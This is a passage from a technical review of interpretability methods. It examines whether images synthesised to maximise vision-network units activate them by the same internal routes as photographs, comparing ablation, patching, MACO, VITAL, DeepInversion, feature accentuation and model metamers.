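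| Adding network | P | Q | R | S | X | Y | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Synthesised image | 0 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the two response patterns are both 0.94, because the four unconnected units respond identically to both images. But P causes the whole response to the photograph, and Q causes the whole response to the synthesised image.

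In the copying network, T simply outputs P, and the other four units again have no connection to it.

| Copying network | P | R | S | X | Y | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 10 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Synthesised image | 10 | 16 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

Here both correlations are exactly 0, yet P causes the response to both images.

*Feature Accentuation* concludes from high correlations that its images drive units "through the same circuits as natural images". But it did not test which units cause the response, so its images could still be like the synthesised one in the adding network. Geirhos and colleagues took low path similarity in Inception-V1 to mean that natural and synthesised images follow different paths. That is a reasonable guess, but the copying network gives a reason to doubt it, because much of the mismatch could lie in units that matter little to the class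 in question.

### A unit that fires for either of two features

If P in the adding network responds to terrier faces and Q to metal cylinders, a synthesised image full of cylinders activates T by a different route from a photograph of a terrier, but by the same route as a photograph of a cylinder. If Q responded to a fine checkerboard instead, as B did, the activations in the table would be the same, but the synthesised image would use a route that photographs never use. Telling these cases apart requires a wide range of photographs that activate the unit, not just the one that activates it most.

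Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, studied a channel in the fifth layer of an AlexNet that responded strongly to both terriers and cylinders. They scored each kernel (the part of a filter that reads one channel of the previous layer) by its importance to the studied channel's response. They then kept the highest-scoring kernels and deleted the rest without retraining, which left a pruned circuit.

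As deletions increased, a circuit chosen using pictures of terriers kept its response to terriers after its response to cylinders had broken down. The reverse held for a circuit chosen using pictures of cylinders. The two circuits shared their kernels in the first layer and diverged after that. As a control, the same pictures were split into two random halves, each containing both terriers and cylinders. The circuits for these halves were largely the same, so the pruning method alone does not explain the divergence.

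Even related features can activate a channel by different routes. For another AlexNet channel, which responded to concentric circles, Hamblin and colleagues used pruning to extract circuits for two arcs at different angles. The two circuits shared less than a tenth of the kernels in either one. So a synthesised image could activate a channel through different kernels than a photograph does merely because its curves are at a different angle.

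Geirhos and colleagues built an unnatural route by hand. They wanted a unit that responds to photographs of feathers but whose synthesised image shows a donut. Their small classifier outputs $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for a synthesised image, and it controls two intermediate units. With $D$ for the activation of an existing donut unit, $F$ for that of an existing feather unit and $k$ for a large constant, the wiring amounts to

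$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)),$$

and the final unit outputs $B + C$. Take $k = 100$. A photograph of a feather with $F = 10$ gives $B = 0$ and $C = 10$. A photograph of a donut gives $B = 0$ too, however strongly it drives $D$. During activation maximisation $E$ is 0, so $C$ stays at zero and the search can raise the output only through $D$ and $B$. When the team rearranged the synthesised images of the whole last layer of Inception-V1 in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

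In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a part of a network a "hidden pathway" if it is silent for natural inputs but affects the output when someone alters the activations. A synthesised image could activate such a pathway through the input alone. Ordinary networks may well contain some, since training on photographs does nothing to keep a pathway silent for other images.

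As one safeguard, Grant and colleagues propose checking which ReLUs are on. For synthesised images, one could list the units that stay at zero for every photograph in a large set, see whether the synthesised image activates any of them, and test whether those units affect the target. This would find $B$, but it would miss a hidden pathway made of units that photographs do activate, but never together.

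### Activation times relevance

A unit can be very active and still irrelevant to the target. One way to correct for this is to weight each earlier unit's activation $a_i$ by how strongly the target's activation $f$ depends on it:

$$r_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

In both toy networks, the derivative is 1 for T's inputs and 0 for the other units. In the adding network, the contributions of P and Q are therefore (4, 0) for the photograph and (0, 4) for the synthesised image, and every other contribution is zero. The cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions is 0, although the activations correlate at 0.94. In the copying network, only P contributes, and its contribution is 10 for both images, so the cosine similarity is 1.

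Hamblin and colleagues scored kernels in the same way. They multiplied each value in a kernel's output by the corresponding derivative, ignored the signs and averaged over positions. *VITAL* weights activations by relevance when it synthesises images, but it uses a different rule to pass relevance back through the layers.

In Inception-V1, each channel in the layer below a class unit adds its average activation times its weight to the logit, so its contribution can be calculated exactly. Comparing these contributions for a photograph of a scorpion and an image synthesised for "scorpion" would show whether the same channels produce the logit in both cases. For earlier layers, the derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can mislead when a response has levelled off.

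Suppose that T responds to either of two features but never exceeds 10:

$$T = 10 - \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - P - Q).$$

A photograph of a terrier with P = 8 and Q = 0 gives T = 8, all of it from P. A synthesised image that contains both features, with P = Q = 12, gives T = 10. A small change in P or Q now has no effect on T, so both derivatives are zero and neither unit appears to contribute, even though T would be 0 if both were removed.

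### Ablation

Ablation removes units and measures what happens to the response. To compare photographs with synthesised images, one could proceed as follows:

1. Use one set of photographs to find the earlier units that contribute most to the target's response.
2. Set those units to zero, or to their average activation over many photographs.
3. Measure what share of its response the target loses for new photographs, and what share it loses for synthesised images.
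4. Remove equally many randomly chosen units and measure the losses again.
5. Repeat the procedure with units chosen by their contribution to the response to synthesised images.

If the losses in step 3 are similar and much larger than those in step 4, the units that produce the response to photographs also produce the response to synthesised images. In the adding network, removing P reduces the response to the photograph from 4 to 0 but leaves the response to the synthesised image at 4. In the copying network, removing P reduces both responses from 10 to 0.

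One has to remove units in groups as well as one at a time. With P = Q = 12 in the example above, removing either P or Q alone leaves T at 10.

The strength of synthesised images can also distort the comparison. Suppose a target outputs ReLU(P + Q − 8), where P and Q are the strengths of two features. A photograph with P = 8 and Q = 4 drives it to 4, and removing Q reduces this to 0, a loss of 100%. A synthesised image with both features ten times as strong drives it to 112, and removing Q leaves 72, a loss of only 36%. The route is the same for both images, but in the synthesised one P alone far exceeds the threshold of 8. Stopping the optimisation once the target's activation matches its response to the photograph would remove most of this problem.

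Step 5 guards against overlooking a route that only the synthesised image uses. If the image also uses the photographs' route, removing the units on that shared route would reduce both responses, and only the reverse test would reveal the extra route.

### Patching

Patching replaces some of the activations that one image produces with those from another, then runs the rest of the network. It can show whether a group of units is enough to transfer a response, while ablation shows only whether the response depends on them.

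In the adding network, replacing P's value in the photograph's run with its value from the synthesised image reduces T from 4 to 0. Replacing Q's value instead raises T to 8. Neither image produced a response of 8 on its own, because neither activated both P and Q.

Patching often mixes parts of different natural activations. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that some pair of natural points will produce an unnatural mixture unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

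An unnatural mixture can produce the expected decision by a route that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues built a network with three ReLU units whose sum decides between classes A and B. Every natural class A input activates one of the first two units, and no natural input activates the third. They added the average difference between the classes to a class B input. The sum rose from 0 to 0.5 and the decision changed to A, but the whole 0.5 came from the third unit. Anyone who looked only at the decision would conclude that the change had recreated the natural route.

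Grant and colleagues consider an unnatural mixture harmless to many claims if it cannot affect the later layers. In the copying network, for example, one could patch R, S, X and Y in any combination without affecting T.

In convolutional layers, the same feature may also appear at different positions in the two images. If a later unit responds to an ear beside an eye, swapping only the ear channel can leave the eye without an ear next to it, which lowers the response even if both images activate the unit through the same channels. Patching between two photographs of the same class would show how large a drop in response to expect from misplaced features alone.

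### The nearest published experiments

No published study appears to have used ablation, patching or pruned circuits to compare photographs with synthesised preferred inputs in an ordinary convolutional network. It is therefore unknown how much of a unit's response to a synthesised image would remain if the units that carry its response to photographs were removed.

Hamblin and colleagues had nearly everything they needed to test whether a synthesised image excites a channel by the same route as photographs do. In one case, 12,864 kernels led to an AlexNet channel, and a circuit of 13 of them gave activations that correlated highly with the originals over 2,000 photographs. The circuit seemed mainly to detect a magenta dot in a certain place, whereas the image synthesised for the full network suggested something far more complex. Some of the response to that image may have come through the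 other 12,851 kernels. Showing the image to the pruned circuit would have tested this, but Hamblin and colleagues report the circuit's activations only for photographs.

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky altered an AlexNet to change its synthesised images. They then kept only the 30% of kernels most important for photographs in the training set, and this restored one channel's original synthesised image, as judged by eye.

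There is more evidence on adversarial examples, which also come from a search against a particular network. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) identifies the critical connections for each image and for each class in LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Compared with normal images, adversarial images shared fewer of these connections with the class the network assigned them to and more with the class it ranked second. The paper concludes that common attacks work through connections that are normally inactive.

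*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) reports an even larger difference for 400 groups of small colour photographs. Each group contained a photograph, an adversarial version of it and a genuine photograph of the class that the network assigned to the adversarial version. The two genuine photographs belonged to different classes, but their pathways were closer to each other than the adversarial image's pathway was to that of the genuine photograph of its assigned class.

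These results make it more plausible that synthesised preferred inputs produce the same response by a different route from natural images. But unlike a preferred input synthesised from noise, an adversarial image still contains nearly everything in the photograph it came from, so it should activate many units typical of its original class.

Extracted paths can also differ unnecessarily. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network in which two different sets of channels accounted equally well for the classification of one picture of a deer. Extracting a path separately for each image can therefore exaggerate the differences between images. The paper's remedy is to extract one path first and then favour similar paths for the other images, so that only necessary differences remain.

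### Blending two images

Another kind of evidence comes from mixing two images pixel by pixel and tracking the response as the proportions change. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) did this with nearly blank images in *SPOOK*. They started with a white picture and repeatedly proposed a random replacement for one randomly chosen pixel value. They kept the change only if it made the network's output vector more similar to a chosen target, and stopped after 50,000 proposals.

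The tests used two networks. OpenCLIP represents images and captions as vectors in the same space, and its target was the vector for a caption such as "a photo of a Irish water spaniel". DINOv3 handles only images, and its target was the average vector of 50 photographs of a class. An attempt succeeded if the image was more similar to its own target than to any of 999 others.

| | OpenCLIP | DINOv3 |
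|---|---|---|
| Own target ranked first | 94.1% | 85.8% |
| Pixel values changed, on average | 0.29% | 0.61% |
| Average similarity to the target | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average similarity of real photographs | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Own target ranked first after equally many random changes | 0.1% | 0.1% |

To a person, the synthesised images look white with a few coloured dots. When Gupta and colleagues blended them with a real photograph of the target, similarity to the target often dropped sharply and recovered only when the photograph made up most of the blend. They conclude that the two images reach the target by distinct "pixel-space routes", which are paths through the space of possible images, not sets of units inside the network.

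A dip in activation when two images are blended does not establish that different units respond to them. Suppose a channel outputs ReLU($c$ − 5) at each position, where $c$ is the contrast of an ear there. Two photographs each contain one ear with a contrast of 8, in different places, so each produces an activation of 3. An equal blend contains both ears at a contrast of 4, so the channel outputs zero.

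Separate routes need not cause a dip in the response either. If P and Q in the adding network change in proportion to the blend, T stays at 4 for every blend of the photograph and the synthesised image. An equal mixture, for example, gives P = 2 and Q = 2.

The dip for the nearly blank images may also have a simpler cause. Blending in a photograph makes the coloured dots fainter and the background busier, which might destroy their effect whatever the photograph shows. The dots seem to work only on a plain background. When Gupta and colleagues started from dense random noise instead of white, the target ranked first for only 0.1% of the OpenCLIP images. Even mild JPEG compression of the finished images cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1% in a sample of 64 targets. Blends with photographs of unrelated classes would test this explanation.

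Both networks are vision transformers, so the result may not carry over to convolutional networks. Gupta and colleagues also did not test blends of two photographs, a comparison needed to judge how unusual the dip is.

In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) tested blends of paired images in Inception-V1. They used 5,000 pairs of photographs of the same class and 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial image made so that the network would assign it to the photograph's class. For each pair, they measured how far the blends' cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability of the class) rose above the higher of the two original images' losses.

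| Blend | Mean rise in loss | Median rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of one class | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Photograph and adversarial image | 5.19 | 5.30 |

Blends of two photographs also dip, but much less. A rise of 0.47 means that the probability of the class falls to about 63% of its value for the worse original, and a rise of 5.30 means that it falls to about 0.5% of that value.

Part of the larger dip must come from content. Each adversarial image began as a photograph of another class, so a blend of a golf ball and an adversarial revolver still partly shows a revolver. A higher score for a rival class can also lower the probability. The most relevant experiment would blend synthesised preferred inputs with photographs and record the target unit's activation in Inception-V1, but neither team did this.

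Vrabel and colleagues also found that a small change to the worst blend can remove the dip. In one example with two photographs of jackfruit, they optimised that blend to lower the loss, changing no pixel value by more than about 5% of the image's maximum. The loss then showed almost no rise along a path of two straight lines from one photograph, through the altered image, to the other. The same procedure connected two synthesised images for "golf ball", one that partly resembled a golf ball and one that contained only fine patterns. However, the change resembles an adversarial perturbation, so the network may recognise the images along the new path partly because of the added pattern.

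## Synthesised images built to respond as photographs do

Plain activation maximisation can produce any image that raises the unit's activation. Several methods restrict the pixels, the distance from a chosen photograph, or the activations in earlier layers, so that the network responds to the synthesised image more as it does to a photograph. All score well on their developers' tests, but some of those tests measure almost the same thing that the method optimises.

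### Natural magnitudes, free phases

MACO restricts only the pixels. Fel, Boissin and colleagues proposed it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, after finding that images synthesised for a vision transformer with the usual Fourier parameterisation had far more energy at high spatial frequencies than photographs. They saw no such excess in images synthesised for older networks such as VGG.

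Each wave in an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The phases largely determine which object a person sees. For example, the waves $\sin x$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x$ along a row of pixels add up to a bright bar with steep sides and a roughly flat top. Shifting the finer wave by half its wavelength changes the sum to $\sin x - \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x$, which has a single sharp peak, although both magnitudes are unchanged.

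MACO sets every magnitude $r$ to its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random transformation that adds noise and enlarges a crop. The magnitudes determine the sum of the squared pixel values, so fixing them is a stricter version of the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used. The search cannot increase the contrast or add static. The restriction is still loose, because an image with random phases also satisfies it and looks something like a picture of clouds.

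Fel and colleagues synthesised 500 class images for each of three networks, of which only ResNetV2 is convolutional. Lower is better for both scores:

| | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| Plausibility, ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| Plausibility, ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| Fréchet distance, FlexiViT | 230.7 | 250.3 | 247.1 |
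| Fréchet distance, ViT | 241.7 | 257.8 | 268.6 |
| Fréchet distance, ResNetV2 | 312.7 | 318.2 | 346.4 |

For ResNetV2, MACO's plausibility score, computed in the network's own layers, is 32% lower than the Fourier method's. Its Fréchet distance, computed in Inception-v3, is less than 2% lower. The two distances are on different scales, but the improvement is clearly more visible in the network the images were made for.

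It is less clear that the fixed magnitudes are responsible. When Fel and colleagues removed every part of MACO except the magnitude constraint on FlexiViT, the plausibility score was 707 and the Fréchet distance 325. The Fourier method without its transformations scored 736 and 313, so the constraint alone made little difference. The full method scored 572 in this experiment and 1,473 in the main one, so the values are comparable only within one experiment. Removing the crops and noise also raised the average logit from 5.1 to 11.7, so the more natural images activate the class unit less.

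*VITAL* provides a better-controlled comparison, because Görgün, Schiele and Fischer gave both methods the same crops and noise. The Fréchet distance, computed with ResNet-50's features, was 15 to 19% lower for MACO in four of five networks and 2% higher in the fifth, DenseNet121. MACO's constraint therefore seems to help moderately when combined with crops and noise.

### Starting from a photograph

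*Feature Accentuation* starts the search from a photograph $x_0$ and penalises changes to the response pattern $f_\ell$ of one layer $\ell$. It maximises

$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \rVert.$$

The method applies the same random transformation to the photograph and the changing image, so that features stay at matching positions. It still uses the Fourier parameterisation, because searching over plain pixels tends to produce adversarial noise.

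A penalty on pixel differences permits faint patterns all over the picture. Take a row of four dark pixels (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), a lighter row (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a striped row (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5). In pixel space, the dark row is 0.20 from the lighter row but only 0.14 from the striped row. A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels outputs zero for both plain rows but not for the striped one. Penalising differences in an early layer's responses therefore suppresses such patterns. If the penalised layer is very deep, however, new objects start to appear across the image.

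The weight $\lambda$ matters as much as the layer. Suppose that moving the response pattern by a distance $d$ raises the unit's activation by $6d - d^2$. With a penalty of $\lambda d$, the best distance is $(6-\lambda)/2$, which is 3 without a penalty and 2 when $\lambda$ is 2. Once $\lambda$ reaches 6, the best distance is 0 and the photograph stays unchanged. (A penalty on the squared distance would always allow some change.) The team found a similar range of useful weights in real networks. Below this range the penalty makes no visible difference, and above it the image looks the same as the photograph. The range differed between Inception-V1 and VGG-11 but varied much less between photographs.

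To test how natural the responses were, the team took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, raised the logit of each photograph's class in Inception-V1, and measured path similarity. They placed the penalty in the first Inception module. With a moderate penalty, the new images were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another, which can happen when an image contains more of what the class has in common. The team calls such images "super-natural".

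This method can easily reach the same-class baseline, because an unmodified photograph already does. The comparison excludes only the pairing of each image with its own starting photograph, so a penalty strong enough to prevent any change would give a normalised similarity of 1 in every layer. Similarity above the baseline is more interesting because it means that raising the logit strengthened features that other photographs of the class share. If those shared features became twice as strong, a correlation of 0.25 between photographs in the earlier model would rise to 0.38.

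With the strongest penalties, similarity was high in early layers and lower in later ones. Some of this decline is expected, because an image that hardly differs from its photograph cannot score far above the baseline.

An accentuated image can produce a natural response even if the original photograph did not contain the feature. When the team accentuated the "school bus" logit in a photograph of an iguana, the image changed substantially, although the network had not associated the iguana with school buses. They therefore recommend a mask that shows only the regions where the feature is already present, as judged by comparison with many other photographs.

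### Matching means and variances

DeepInversion makes no reference to any particular photograph. Yin and colleagues noticed that many trained networks already store statistics about their training images. A batch normalisation layer rescales each channel during training, and for this it keeps a running mean $\hat\mu_l$ and variance $\hat\sigma_l^2$ of the channel's activations. DeepInversion starts from noise and minimises

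$$L_{\text{class}} + R_{\text{prior}} + \alpha \sum_l \Big(\lVert \mu_l - \hat\mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2 - \hat\sigma_l^2 \rVert\Big),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is low when the network assigns the images to the intended classes, $R_{\text{prior}}$ limits pixel values and noise, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the statistics of the images under construction.

Those statistics come from a whole batch of images, and the stored values come from photographs of all classes. In a large mixed batch, some images can have a lot of fur and others none, as in the training set. An image synthesised alone has to match the average over all classes. This probably explains why the method depends so much on batch size. In *VITAL*'s experiments, the Fréchet distance for ResNet-50 was 36 with batches of 64 images and 124 with single images.

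Two distributions can also have the same mean and variance but differ greatly. Suppose photographs drive a channel to 10 at a tenth of the positions and to 0 elsewhere, which gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. A synthesised batch with −2 at half the positions and 4 at the other half has the same mean and variance. (Negative values are possible because the normalisation comes before the ReLU.) The photographs contain a few clear instances of the feature, while the synthesised batch has a weak trace of it at half the positions.

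### Matching sorted activations

*VITAL* avoids this problem by matching the whole distribution of each channel's activations to that of references taken from photographs, instead of maximising the unit. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For a channel in the middle of the network, they are the 50 photograph patches that activate the channel most, each from a different photograph.

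Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations (2, 6, 0, 4) for a reference photograph and (3, 0, 7, 1) for the image under construction:

1. Sort the photograph's activations, which gives 0, 2, 4, 6.
2. Rank the synthesised image's activations from the lowest. The four positions have ranks 3, 1, 4 and 2.
3. Give each position the photograph's activation of the same rank as a target, here (4, 0, 6, 2).
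4. Compute the mean squared difference from the target, (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75.
5. Change the pixels to reduce it. Here this means raising the first and last activations and lowering the third.

When there are several references, the method first averages their sorted lists. It repeats the calculation for every channel in a few layers (five in ResNet-50) and adds the results.

This objective penalises repetition. An image that covers the grid with one feature, (7, 7, 7, 7), has a loss of 21. But any reordering of the photograph's own values has a loss of zero, so the objective only indirectly controls where features appear. Görgün and colleagues blame distribution matching for lost detail and unrealistic structure in some images, such as one of a Persian cat.

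For channels in the middle of the network, they multiply each activation by its relevance to the target before matching. They compute this relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the target unit's output and divides it among the units of earlier layers. If photographs of birds usually contain grass, a channel that responds to grass will be active in the references for a beak unit, but its relevance should be near zero, so the synthesised image need not contain grass. When they tried the weighting on the class "agaric", a mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and its colour remained.

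*VITAL* compares the methods on ResNet-50 by Fréchet distance and by how often CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, picks the right class out of 1,000 descriptions:

| | Fréchet distance | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% |

VITAL's images come close to photographs on CLIP recognition, while DeepInversion has the lower Fréchet distance.

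The MACO images in this comparison may be worse than the method can produce. Fel and colleagues showed MACO images made for ResNetV2 to six other networks, which recognised 82 to 97% of them. In *VITAL*, even the ResNet-50 that the images were made for recognised only 29%. The two teams used different network versions, software and image sizes, any of which could matter.

VITAL's images also activate channels at strengths closer to those produced by photographs. In the test on 90 channels of ResNet-50, they activated the channel more than a randomly chosen top-activating photograph did about 56% of the time, compared with 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO.

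### Which network's features the Fréchet distance uses

According to the text of *VITAL*, the Fréchet distances in the main results use ResNet-50's features for every network. The appendix lists two sets of distances, one computed with ResNet-50's features and one with those of the network under study, and the main results match the second set. For ResNet-50 the two are the same. For the other networks, the choice changes how much better VITAL appears to be than MACO:

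| Network studied | MACO / VITAL, own features | Ratio | MACO / VITAL, ResNet-50 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | 62.6 / 3.9 | 16.0 | 369.6 / 88.6 | 4.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.80 / 0.27 | 6.7 | 418.6 / 79.4 | 5.3 |
| ViT-L-16 | 947.0 / 126.3 | 7.5 | 371.5 / 128.0 | 2.9 |
| ViT-L-32 | 2,318.9 / 147.3 | 15.7 | 280.8 / 174.3 | 1.6 |

VITAL is better in every row, but its advantage is always smaller when distances are measured in another network's features. Each network's own features also give distances on a different scale, so the 0.27 for DenseNet121 does not mean that its images are more realistic than those of the other networks.

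For DenseNet121, even the ranking of the methods depends on which network's features are used to score them. DeepInversion scores better than VITAL in DenseNet121's own features (0.20 against 0.27, where lower is better) but worse in ResNet-50's (93 against 79).

### Scores that the objective already guarantees

One would expect these reversals if a method were partly optimising the score used to evaluate it. DeepInversion matches each channel's mean and variance, and the Fréchet distance compares means and covariances. If a VITAL image matched its references perfectly in the last block, its channel averages would equal the references' mean values, because reordering a channel's activations does not change their average. ResNet-50's class units, like Inception-V1's, compute weighted sums of channel averages, so the image's logit for every class would equal the references' mean logit.

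The network would almost certainly assign an image to the right class if its channel averages matched those of photographs from that class, so VITAL's 99.9% recognition rate on ResNet-50 follows almost directly from its objective. The Fréchet distance uses the same averages, so a perfect match would also remove most of the difference in means.

Two further experiments in *VITAL* support this. When the team added 20 photographs from other classes to the references, ResNet-50 still recognised 99.93% of the synthesised images, but CLIP's recognition fell from 67% to 47%. When they reduced the number of references from 50 to 5, the Fréchet distance improved from 59 to 40, but CLIP's recognition fell from 67% to 58%. Averages over five photographs probably vary more from image to image than averages over 50, which brings the spread of the responses closer to that of real photographs without making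 any single image clearer.

Fréchet distances measured in a network's own features can be misleading. On DenseNet121, DeepInversion's distance is one ninth of MACO's, but CLIP recognised only 10.0% of DeepInversion's images, compared with 9.3% of MACO's.

*Feature Accentuation* has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its penalty directly limits how far the response in the first Inception module can differ from the response to one photograph, and indirectly limits the difference in the layers just before and after, so high similarity in those layers is guaranteed. The result is more informative in the middle of the network, where conventional images had scored about zero, although keeping the response close to a photograph's in an early layer also limits how much it can differ in later ones.

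A high score on an optimised quantity shows that the search succeeded, but not that the network responds to the images as it does to photographs in respects that the objective left out. For example, VITAL's objective leaves out the positions of features, so its images could still score poorly on path similarity when the calculation keeps every position. No published study appears to have run that comparison on images from MACO or VITAL.

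CLIP plays no part in any of the objectives, so its verdict is better evidence that VITAL's images resemble their classes. It does not show that ResNet-50's own units respond to them in a natural way. Yin and colleagues have a test that is closer to this question. They trained a new network only on synthesised images, with the original network's outputs as labels, and then tested it on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the results with a ResNet-34 as the original network were:

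| Images used for training | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the class only | 13.6% |
| With limits on pixel values and noise | 30.0% |
| With matched means and variances | 91.4% |
| The original network | 95.4% |

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on 140,000 DeepInversion images reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the original network. The images must contain many of the features of photographs for the new network to have learned to classify photographs this well. They may also contain unnatural features, which would have little effect on the network's accuracy.

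### Preferences that photographs never reveal

Requiring a synthesised image to produce a natural response can hide some of the features that activate a unit. For example, unit U added the outputs of an ear detector, A, and a checkerboard detector, B. Plain activation maximisation found an image with A at 0 and B at 30. The image was a poor guide to how U responds to photographs, but it revealed that a checkerboard activates U.

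VITAL would hide this. If B is zero for every reference photograph, its target is zero at every position, so the image shows an ear. MACO would limit the checkerboard to what natural magnitudes permit. Feature accentuation might still show some of it, because it penalises equal changes in A and B equally.

Leaving out the checkerboard helps someone who wants to know what U does with photographs, but someone who wants to know how U could fail on unusual images needs to see it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to leave the natural spectrum, for instance to expose a misleading feature the network relies on, and that it would then score worse on their measures. *Feature Accentuation* describes the same conflict with its own penalty.

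A method that synthesises images by copying the statistics of photographs can miss a trojan. Someone plants a trojan during training so that the network outputs a chosen class whenever a certain trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the picture. Ordinary photographs of the class do not contain the trigger, so their statistics would not lead the method to draw it.

Maximisation does not reliably find trojans either. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes an entry by Tagade and Rumbelow that used weak restrictions meant to give the images natural activation paths. They found that maximising the logit tended to hide trojans behind the class's stronger natural features, so they switched to an objective based on cosine similarity. Even then, reliable detection would probably need larger batches and careful tuning to make the images varied enough. Removing the restrictions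 is therefore not enough to reveal everything a unit responds to, because the search still favours whatever raises the activation most easily.

VITAL also reintroduces a weakness of photographs, which can show things the unit doesn't respond to. For the unit that responds only to grass, any cows in the reference images would also appear in the synthesised image, unless accurate relevance scores removed them.

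### Natural responses to images that look like noise

An image can produce the same responses as a photograph in one layer of a network but look like nothing recognisable. Feather and colleagues made their model metamers by searching for such images, a method called feature inversion. *MAME*, which introduces a later method for exploring metamers with human feedback, defines them as stimuli that differ physically but that a given system, human or artificial, processes as equivalent.

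Feather and colleagues started from white noise and synthesised images to match a network's response to a photograph at a chosen layer. They accepted an image only if the network assigned it to the same class as the photograph and the two responses matched far more closely than responses to random pairs of photographs on three measures, including the Pearson and Spearman correlations. The correlations were typically close to 1. Since each layer computes its output from the one before, responses in all later layers matched too. Responses in earlier layers did not have to match and generally differed.

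People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised those matched in early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Their accuracy was near chance (about 6%) for images matched in the last layers. This happened in all ten networks of the main experiments, including five trained on larger collections than ImageNet. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

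This is less surprising given the number of dimensions involved. An image for ResNet-50 has 150,528 pixel values, while the network's last layer before the class units has only 2,048 channel averages. At least 148,480 independent directions therefore remain in which a very small change to the image leaves all those averages the same. Most such changes look like static, so a search that starts from static can match the averages without removing it.

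A metamer matched in a late layer would do very well on any comparison confined to that layer or later ones, because its responses there are as strong as those to natural images, their pattern is nearly identical to a photograph's, and the network assigns it the correct class. In the layer-by-layer comparison, it would score low in the early layers and high in the last ones, much as conventional synthesised images do in Inception-V1. An image can therefore produce responses very similar to a photograph's in the last layers while having almost nothing visible in common with it.

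This also helps explain why the more successful methods restrict activity in early layers. When Görgün and colleagues matched only the early layers of ResNet-50, VITAL's images had the right colours and textures but little structure. Matching only deeper layers gave more shape but also more high-frequency noise. They found that matching the first and last blocks together was enough to produce good images.

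Changing the network can also make metamers more recognisable. In every case that Feather and colleagues tried, people recognised metamers from robust networks more often, though not as often as photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Across 25 robust networks, however, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

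Feather and colleagues left out the usual penalties on noise because a penalty can make an image look natural without changing what the network is insensitive to. When they added a smoothness penalty for a standard AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, but still fewer than for a robust network. Fel and colleagues used MACO for feature inversion, so their images had natural magnitudes from the start. They matched photographs' responses in the penultimate layer of a vision transformer to see which parts of the photographs the network had kept. Some of what appears in these images comes from the fixed magnitudes, and the matched responses alone are not enough to tell which parts.

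## What the difference implies for explaining a unit

In the middle layers of Inception-V1, an image synthesised for a class is no more similar to photographs of that class than photographs of other classes are. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes photographs. Their argument has three premises:

1. An explanation of a unit should describe how the unit handles natural images.
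2. If an image describes this, the network should process that image much as it processes natural images.
3. The network does not process synthesised preferred inputs that way.

If all three are true, synthesised preferred inputs do not explain the unit. There are reasonable objections to each.

### Explaining responses to photographs

Geirhos and colleagues take the first premise from other researchers' claims about these images. Erhan and colleagues, for example, hoped that the pattern a unit responds to most would be a good first approximation of what the unit does. *Feature Visualization* presents its images as a way to see how GoogLeNet builds up its understanding of pictures.

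A unit has a response to every possible image, and photographs are a tiny fraction of possible images. Someone looking for a trojan may care more about the unit's responses to images that aren't photographs.

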